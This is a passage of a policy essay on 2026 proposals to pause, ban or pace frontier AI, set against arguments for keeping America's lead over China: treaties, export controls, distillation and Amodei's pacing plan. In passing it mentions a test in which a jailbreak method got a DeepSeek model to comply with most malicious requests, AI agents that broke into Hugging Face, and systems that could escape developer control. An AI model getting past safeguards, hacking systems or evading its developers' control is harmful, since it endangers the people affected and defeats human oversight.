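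The text's brevity probably helped it attract signatories, since they did not have to agree on who would enforce the prohibition, how to measure a scientific consensus, or whether companies should stop training models that fall short of superintelligence.

### Pausing in the United States first

In 2026 the campaign reached Congress and the courts. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. On 10 August Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause and reminding them of their promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause or delay new models if its safety procedures fell behind. Meta and OpenAI had said in 2025 that they would stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk without adequate safeguards.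 Sanders said the time to pause had come, but those policies let the companies decide when that is.

On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a forthcoming bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce both measures. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

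The pause would end once the agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Officials could meet that condition long before anyone learned to control a superintelligence. The permanent ban may be broader than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would call that AGI, and a court might find that some existing models already qualify. MIRI defines superintelligence much more narrowly, as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in every activity of strategic importance.

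On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

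- recursive self-improvement of AI systems
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. They quote executives' warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Unlike the hacking claims, which concern events that have already happened, the claim against building AGI rests largely on forecasts, and a judge would have to decide how much proof to require before forbidding a product that may not exist yet. Even a complete victory would bind only the five companies.

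Several states want narrower orders. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A group of eight other states wants to stop the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models share human values. After Florida's request in September, an OpenAI spokesman said the company had paused training its most capable models and would resume only with more safeguards (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

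### Public opinion

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but not necessarily to stop. In a September 2026 survey of US adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly half, or slightly fewer, said the same of competing with China (Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

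The figures had hardly changed since the winter. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports a survey of US adults from 17 to 23 February, in which 63 per cent said too quickly, 19 per cent about the right pace and 2 per cent too slowly. The two surveys are not exactly comparable, because 16 per cent of the February respondents were not sure, while almost everyone in the later survey chose one of the three answers. Even so, the results do not suggest that the Hugging Face incident changed many minds about speed.

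Wording matters more when a poll mentions a trade-off. When Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach that manages potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in 10 chose the careful approach. But few people object to being careful, and Fox News did not ask how much of a lead voters would give up for it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

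The strongest support for a ban comes from a 2025 poll quoted in a reader's comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). It found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. Superhuman AI did not exist, so respondents could agree without giving up anything they used.

### Pausing if rivals do the same

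Some company leaders who would not stop alone have said they might pause or slow down if others did too. According to a bill text from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too. The text also quotes Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Amodei was talking about slowing down rather than pausing, and he has since rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

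The campaign group ControlAI has a more definite proposal. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour call for an international agreement whose restrictions take effect only when a critical mass of countries has joined. Members would restrict exports to countries that broke the rules, impose sanctions or trade embargoes on them, and claim a right of self-defence against any country pursuing superintelligence. The threshold would remove the stag hunt's risk of being the first to cooperate and having to do so alone, but the race could be over before enough countries join.

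Leahy and Alfour call an American ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament" and doubt that it would work. Companies could build abroad or find better algorithms for the data centres they already have. The early language model GPT-2 may originally have cost about $43,000 to train, and an equivalent model now costs about $73.

They do support national bans on superintelligence itself, because superintelligence would threaten the country that built it. They think chips and current models are different, because a country that gave them up alone would lose military and economic power. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, since developers reach more powerful AI by improving chips and current models, and nobody knows which improvement will be the dangerous one.

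### A treaty with limits on computing

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unregulated. The ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train. People could go on using existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

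A limit on computing would soon become ineffective if research continued. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. A single discovery can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

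The draft therefore also forbids research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to monitor. It allows specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the limits last. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, which would help inspectors track it.

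Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could extend to disrupting a project by other means. The restrictions would last until researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods worked. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to carry on the work. All this might take decades.

Scher and colleagues disagree with people who would prefer to wait for clearer signs of danger. They argue that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one. Others think a short pause would be enough because AI systems could do the safety research quickly. But a weak system may be unable to solve the problem, and a system strong enough to solve it may be unsafe to trust.

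Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign such a treaty, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency. MIRI also wants governments to prepare an "off-switch" now by tracking chips, moving advanced AI work to secure sites and deciding who could order a halt. Governments could prepare the off-switch without having decided to use it.

### The cost to the leader

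The most common objection to a pause is that it gives away the lead, which is true if the pause is unilateral. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Even a worldwide treaty would sacrifice the American lead. Scher and colleagues count this as a drawback but accept it because they think racing is more dangerous.

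A treaty also has to deal with states that refuse to join. Yudkowsky and Soares note that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons against its enemies, because its leaders do not want to die. If a leader failed to understand the danger, an alliance of major powers could warn that it would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its own survival.

North Korea built nuclear weapons after leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without joining it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these cases. They regard a single superintelligence built outside the treaty they propose as comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange, so an agreement that worked only as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would fail by their own standard.

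### When a pause ends

Critics also fear a sudden jump in AI capabilities when a pause ends. Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years but allow research and chip production to continue. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, it will be nine times as efficient when the ban ends. If the supply of chips also doubles over the same period, the first new training run could use the equivalent of 18 times as much computing as the last one before the pause. Abilities that would have emerged over several generations of models could then arrive in one, leaving less time to find faults.

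Ideas and chips can build up during a pause, which is a serious weakness if the pause is short and ends on a fixed date. A treaty that also restricts research would prevent most of the build-up of ideas, and officials could raise the limits gradually. But the MIRI draft would leave existing chips in place and allow factories to make more under supervision. Scher and colleagues concede that a state that broke the agreement might then build superintelligence quickly, and that rebuilding could take a decade or more if governments instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. They kept the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

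### Lives lost to delay

A halt could also delay medical advances that would save lives. About 60 million people die each year, a little over 0.7 per cent of the world's population. Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. On a rough calculation that counts only people alive now, a year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent could justify a delay of at most about 14 years, even if it removed the danger completely, while someone who put it at 90 per cent could justify a far longer one.

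The calculation exaggerates the harm of waiting, because no technology would end all deaths at once. It also ignores future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. If the calculation assumed smaller medical gains, or gave some weight to people not yet born, a risk of 10 per cent could justify a halt of several decades. The MIRI draft reduces the harm of waiting by allowing specialised AI and the continued use of existing models, but it would still hold back more capable general models that might help medical researchers.

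### Power for the enforcers

To prevent anyone from building superintelligence, a government needs to know where the chips are and what researchers are doing with them. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the powers this requires, but they consider the alternative worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled power. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal authority, public reporting and shared international control.

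Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would add little to their power. They also point out that the treaty would stop governments themselves from building superintelligence. Inspectors would not need to search homes, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

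The reply is more convincing for citizens of the leading powers than for people in other countries. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and states that stayed out would lose access to advanced AI chips.

It also depends on how long the ban lasts. If research or chip design kept advancing, ordinary computers might eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models, and enforcement would become far more intrusive. The book's website concedes that monitoring cannot last forever and that humanity will need some other way out. One idea it discusses is making people more intelligent so they have a better chance of solving the alignment problem.

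## The case for keeping the lead

Many American officials reject a halt because they expect China to continue anyway. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters on 15 September 2026 that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium, with "serious national security implications for every American family". He also rejected an international agency to regulate AI, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Two days earlier, President Trump had dismissed the companies' calls for restraint, saying that "whoever wins with AI wins", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

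In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan opens by predicting that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the most detailed case for keeping the lead. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, so the paper's factual claims need more checking than its logic.

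### What a lead is worth

The most concrete argument for keeping the lead is that the side ahead can find software flaws first, then repair its own systems or attack its rival's. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws. Brian Mast, a Republican congressman, thinks even a six-day lead would matter, according to an article reposted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

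This argument does not depend on superintelligence, but it supports only a temporary advantage. Anthropic bases its case for a lasting one on AI's effect on other research. If better models speed up work on chips, biotechnology and materials, a lead in AI will extend to most military technology.

Economic growth could have a similar effect. In *AI Race*, a reply to the 2023 pause letter, Prasad and Welch argue that the first country with economically transformative AI could pull steadily ahead of its rival. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year in one while the other grows at 3 per cent. After ten years the first is almost twice as large as the second. Prasad and Welch point to the Second World War, in which Germany and Japan began with better forces but lost to countries that could produce far more.

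Aschenbrenner went further in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, where he wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations to beat China to AGI. Many people in Washington read the essay, and much of the later argument follows its outline.

Anthropic also fears that AI would make dictatorship harder to reverse. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, which limits how much they can repress. AI could do that work instead. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to monitor people on a scale human officers could not manage, and China exports similar technology to other autocracies.

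The evidence from Xinjiang is a good guide to how the Chinese government would use AI at home, but it is weaker support for keeping the lead, because China could automate repression with models several months behind the best. An American lead would protect people in China only if it were very large, and it matters more for countries that a stronger China might dominate. In terms of the race models, Anthropic is arguing that *e*, the harm from a rival's safe victory, is high.

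### Who sets the safety standards

Supporters of keeping the lead also claim that it makes AI safer. When rivals are nearly level, companies have a reason to release models before they finish testing them, and governments hesitate to regulate. A company with a large lead can test for longer without being overtaken.

Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take less care. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese companies published any results of safety tests. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried a common method of getting past models' safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Users can also remove the safeguards from the downloadable models that many Chinese companies publish.

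These figures concern misuse by people and provide little evidence about loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a leading American company.

Bessent sees the lead as a source of bargaining power. In May 2026, during a summit in Beijing, he said the lead was why China wanted to discuss limits on AI, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. By September he was warning that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). The two remarks are compatible but suggest different policies. A government that bargains with its lead must be willing to give some of it up, and few governments would do so if their survival depended on it.

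### Going faster and slowing the rival

A country can extend its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. These have different effects on safety, though politicians often speak of them as one policy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American AI is six steps ahead and that each country advances one step a month. China then needs six months to reach the current American level. If export controls halve China's speed, it needs 12 months, and American developers don't have to work faster. If the United States instead doubles its own speed for six months, its lead also grows to 12 months, but its developers reach more dangerous models much sooner. Someone who fears losing control of AI could therefore support export controls and oppose faster American development.

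The Trump administration's allies disagree about the controls on chip sales to China. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, has defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology and argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China has less reason to develop its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided. Anthropic thinks selling the chips to China would give up America's main advantage.

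Sacks and Johnson are also less opposed to slowing down than their talk of a race suggests. In September 2026 Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to stop building superintelligence but should not ask for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Johnson also said that companies should slow down if they wanted to. Yet a voluntary slowdown by the leading companies would reduce the American lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length. Sacks and Johnson must therefore object partly to government control of the industry, which is a separate issue from competition with China.

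### How export controls work

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced broad limits on sales to China. Exporters need a licence, which the bureau can refuse, to send China chips above a set level of performance. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Without that provision the rules would achieve little, since factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips.

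Other rules restrict the machines that make chips. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the equipment for this, and China can't buy it. Chinese factories can still use an older generation of machines, and Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling and servicing those too.

To run this system, Washington needs Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to accept losses for their own companies, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) notes. Smuggling is another weakness. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Under the Action Plan, officials are to look into chips that can report their location, according to the legal summary *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

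The policy has changed direction more than once. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and restricted exports of some models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Renting chips remained a large gap in the export controls. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still use one over the internet, because the law covered chip sales but not remote access. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their main models this way in South-East Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

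The administration acted by regulation instead. A new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule applies to chip exports rather than rental contracts. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there.

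"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than companies use to train a leading model. The limit applies to the combined total of linked sites, so operators can't avoid it by spreading the work across them.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes two further changes. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The firm thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre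 deals could be challenged.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese companies?

The controls have made computing power scarce in China. Anthropic cites an analysis of product plans which found that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures leave out other Chinese chipmakers and the American chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented, but they do show that Huawei is far from replacing Nvidia.

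Chinese executives say much the same. Several have named the shortage of chips as a main obstacle to better models, and one described the effect of access to restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". They may exaggerate, since they want to buy more, but their companies' actions also suggest a shortage. DeepSeek trained one of its models on American chips that it could not legally buy, according to American government and media reports that Anthropic cites, and Alibaba and ByteDance turned to data centres abroad. The companies would have had less reason to do this if China made enough good chips.

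It is much less certain that scarcity has kept Chinese models far behind, because they have stayed within months of American ones. Anthropic attributes this to talented staff and two illicit sources of help, restricted chips and distillation. This may be right, but it makes the theory that the controls work hard to disprove, because its supporters can credit the controls if Chinese companies fall behind and blame loopholes if they keep up.

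The competing explanation is that ideas can partly replace chips. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning longer before replying. OpenAI said little about its methods, but DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. Anthropic replies that finding better methods also takes computing power, because researchers need it to run experiments. On that view, a chip shortage does more damage as AI takes over more of the research.

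The November rule offers a partial test of whether foreign data centres have been as important as Anthropic believes. If they have, Chinese releases should become less frequent or less impressive during 2027, unless smugglers replace the lost computing power. Anthropic predicts that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

### The distillation dispute

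A company can give its own model many of a stronger model's abilities, at a small fraction of the cost, by training it on the stronger model's answers to millions of questions. This is called distillation, and it is ordinary practice when the stronger model's owner permits it. For example, Apple pays Google to distil its Gemini model for the Siri assistant, according to The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026).

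The American complaint is about copying without permission. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Free Press also cites Moonshot's Kimi K3 identifying itself as Claude as a sign of copying. DeepSeek's V3 has called itself ChatGPT. These misidentifications are weaker evidence than the account records, because the internet contains a lot of chatbot-written text, and a model can pick up another's name from it without anyone having distilled the other model.

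It is unclear whether American law prohibits this kind of copying. Anthropic calls it industrial espionage but also wants Congress to clarify that these "distillation attacks" are illegal, which suggests that prosecutors could not count on winning under current law.

It is harder to judge how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. The Free Press thinks it has helped them a great deal, but also credits them with ingenuity. Anthropic cites an article in Chinese state-owned media that called distillation a "back door" on which the companies depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that saves them from preparing their own data. Distillation should help a company less as it catches up, because there is less left to copy.

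### Beijing's case for self-reliance

The Chinese government makes its own version of the argument. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI and told officials to master core technologies such as advanced chips, according to the state news agency Xinhua. China's main planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government that sees AI this way has good reason to avoid depending on a rival for the chips that run it, especially when that rival has declared it wants unchallenged dominance.

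Critics of export controls argue that the controls push China to build the industry the United States should fear most. Anthropic answers that Beijing began its Made in China 2025 programme and its national chip fund years before the controls. The controls therefore did not create the ambition, though they may have strengthened it. The critics' remedy, selling American chips to China, is also doubtful. The executive who praised American chips dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency, so sales might provide the computing power without creating the dependence Sacks hopes for.

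If China learns to make enough good chips, its other advantages will matter more. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, point out that China generated more electricity in 2024 than the United States, the European Union and India combined. They regard chips as China's main constraint, but think it is easing. The controls therefore delay China, though nobody knows for how long.

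### Is there a race to win?

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest is not a race because it has no finish line, unlike the space race, which ended when Americans walked on the Moon. In their view, a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do research or threatening it into submission. They think politicians who mean this by "winning" should say so.

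Prasad and Welch had already answered part of this objection. Falling behind can be harmful even in a contest that has no end. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany competed to build battleships, and neither could win for good, but each feared being weaker when a war came. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line and describes a continuing contest for advantage. The objection therefore weakens Aschenbrenner's position and the slogans more than it weakens the milder claim that it is better to be ahead.

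Arbel and Tokson's other main point is that knowledge leaks. Google published the design of the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek was able to respond quickly to o1 because o1's release proved that the approach worked and showed competitors where to concentrate their efforts. A country that speeds up may therefore help its rival speed up too.

But Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies, such as advanced chipmaking equipment and stealth aircraft, have stayed in few hands for decades because they depend on factories, capital and practical skill, which can't be downloaded. If ideas spread quickly and factories don't, developing AI faster, which is one half of the American strategy, gains little. The other half, controls on chips and chipmaking machines, protects the part of the lead that is hardest to copy.

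Recursive self-improvement is the most serious challenge to Arbel and Tokson's view, since it might let a small lead grow by itself. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the limits, while Anthropic expects the advantage in computing power to compound. Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that research is rapidly being automated give more reason to take this possibility seriously, but they do not show that a leader could outpace its rivals indefinitely.

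Klaassen and McDonald think Washington should focus on the adoption of AI rather than on building the best model. They argue that a model close to the best is good enough for most industries, and that the larger gains come from using it widely. They cite a 2025 survey in which 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32 per cent in the United States. They think careful testing and public oversight would make people more willing to use AI and so help the United States compete. Anthropic accepts that adoption matters but ranks the ability of the best models first, as one would expect if its main concerns are cyberattacks and military research.

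### Who promoted the idea

American companies have for years cited the race when asking for money and lighter regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the practice to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones.

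The campaign to keep America's lead grew as more money went into AI. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence contractor Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell him that America "Must Win the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Action Plan, including in its request for looser copyright rules. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests said it would let China take the lead. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy companies, chips and data centres.

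This history is a good reason to distrust companies' claims about what China is doing, particularly when a subsidy or an exemption depends on them. Transformer also found that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. But a claim that benefits a company can still be true, and the companies' interests sometimes conflict. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, while Anthropic wants to stop those sales. Transformer discloses that its own main funder also supported research groups that influenced the Biden administration's controls.

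Lobbying explains even less of what happened in September 2026. By then the heads of several leading companies were asking to slow down, but Trump and Bessent insisted on racing.

### Does the policy create the rivalry?

Arbel and Tokson suspect that the belief in a race is self-fulfilling. Each government's spending alarms the other, as in any security dilemma, and each round of alarm looks like proof of a race. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 complained that the Action Plan's first line, about global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

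Prasad and Welch think weakness is more dangerous because it can lead leaders to believe that they must act now or never. They argue that if China briefly drew level with the United States and did not expect to stay there, Xi might see his last good chance to seize Taiwan, so a secure American lead would keep the peace. But one case they mention, Japan's attack on the United States in late 1941, supports the critics. Japan's leaders attacked partly because they expected to become more dependent on the United States if they waited. China might reason the same way if it expected export controls to leave it permanently behind. Both dangers are real, and the history does not show which is greater.

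The race may also weaken safety inside the leading country. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Johnson answered that safety research advances along with the technology (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). He was presenting an accord in which AI companies promised internal controls and outside review. These promises are voluntary, so a company can abandon them if it thinks its lead is shrinking.

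Supporters of the lead can fairly reply that export controls have not prevented diplomacy. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Washington said in September 2026 it was open to discussing shared risks with China. The two governments then agreed to share methods for testing models and to warn each other of serious incidents. This fits Bessent's view that China negotiates because it is behind, though the Hugging Face incident had also given both sides a reason to talk. The agreement contains no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Bessent described the agreement in a speech in the second week of November, and within days the administration issued the rule on remote access, tightening its controls without offering to relax any of them in return for Chinese restraint.

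## The case for slowing only as far as the lead allows

A country or company that is ahead can use part of its lead for safety work and still stay in front. Most of the calls for restraint from inside the industry in 2026 rest on this idea. They began in July with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It says society might need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

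The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, the chief scientist of Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Their request was modest, since a person could want the ability to slow down without thinking it was time to use it. Some went further in personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

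By September Pachocki thought the time to slow down was close. Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he wrote in an essay that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Altman reposted the essay and called it important, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

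### Amodei's plan

Amodei published his own call for pacing less than a week later. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have done much with the extra time. Models were too weak then to deceive people or carry out attacks, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He believes an extra year or two, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

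His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine training methods as well as finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement are legally difficult and would need government support.
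3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps need not come in order. Anthropic committed itself to the first immediately and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

Within a day Altman, Musk and Hassabis had endorsed the call for pacing. This agreement among competitors was notable, but supporting a joint slowdown did not commit any of them to slow down alone. Even Anthropic had at that point promised only to let inspectors in.

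Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier AI development more generally. He gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed it could be built safely.

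Amodei and MIRI differ mainly on whether careful work can make the risk small. If it can, a leader has good reason to keep going, but slowly. If today's methods would fail however carefully a company applied them, slowing down would only delay the disaster.

Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones shows how a speed limit might work. If a company produces a new generation every 91 days and cannot start on the next until the wait is over, the cycle grows to 105 days and progress slows by about 13 per cent. If AI research became so fast that a generation took only 14 days, the same wait would halve its speed. The limit therefore has little effect now but would have a much larger one if self-improvement accelerated sharply. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because the company could keep using older models for research during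 the wait.

### What a lead can buy

To see how much time a leader can gain by slowing down, suppose it is seven months ahead of a follower. If one step is the progress a developer makes in a month at full speed, the leader starts at step 7 and the follower at step 0.

If the leader halves its speed and the follower does not, the gap shrinks by half a step a month. The follower catches up after 14 months, when both are at step 14. At full speed the leader would have reached step 14 in seven months, so slowing down delays that level of AI by seven months.

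A leader acting alone can gain no more time than the length of its lead, however much it slows. If it is seven months ahead, the follower catches up after seven months if the leader stops completely and after 28 months if it slows by a quarter, but the total delay is seven months in both cases.

To stay ahead, the leader has to stop slowing down before its lead runs out. With a seven-month lead, eight months at half speed would use up four months and leave three.

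These results depend on the follower's speed staying the same, which it may not. In general, if the leader is *L* months ahead and moves at speed *s*, a follower moving at a higher speed *v* catches up after *L*/(*v* − *s*) months. When full speed is 1, the delay is (1 − *s*) times that figure.

| Situation | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Follower catches up after | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
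| Leader halves its speed | 0.5 | 1 | 14 months | 7 months |
| Leader stops | 0 | 1 | 7 months | 7 months |
| Follower has less to copy | 0.5 | 0.8 | 23.3 months | 11.7 months |
| Export controls slow the follower | 0.5 | 0.7 | 35 months | 17.5 months |
| AI doubles everyone's research speed | 1 | 2 | 7 months | 3.5 months |

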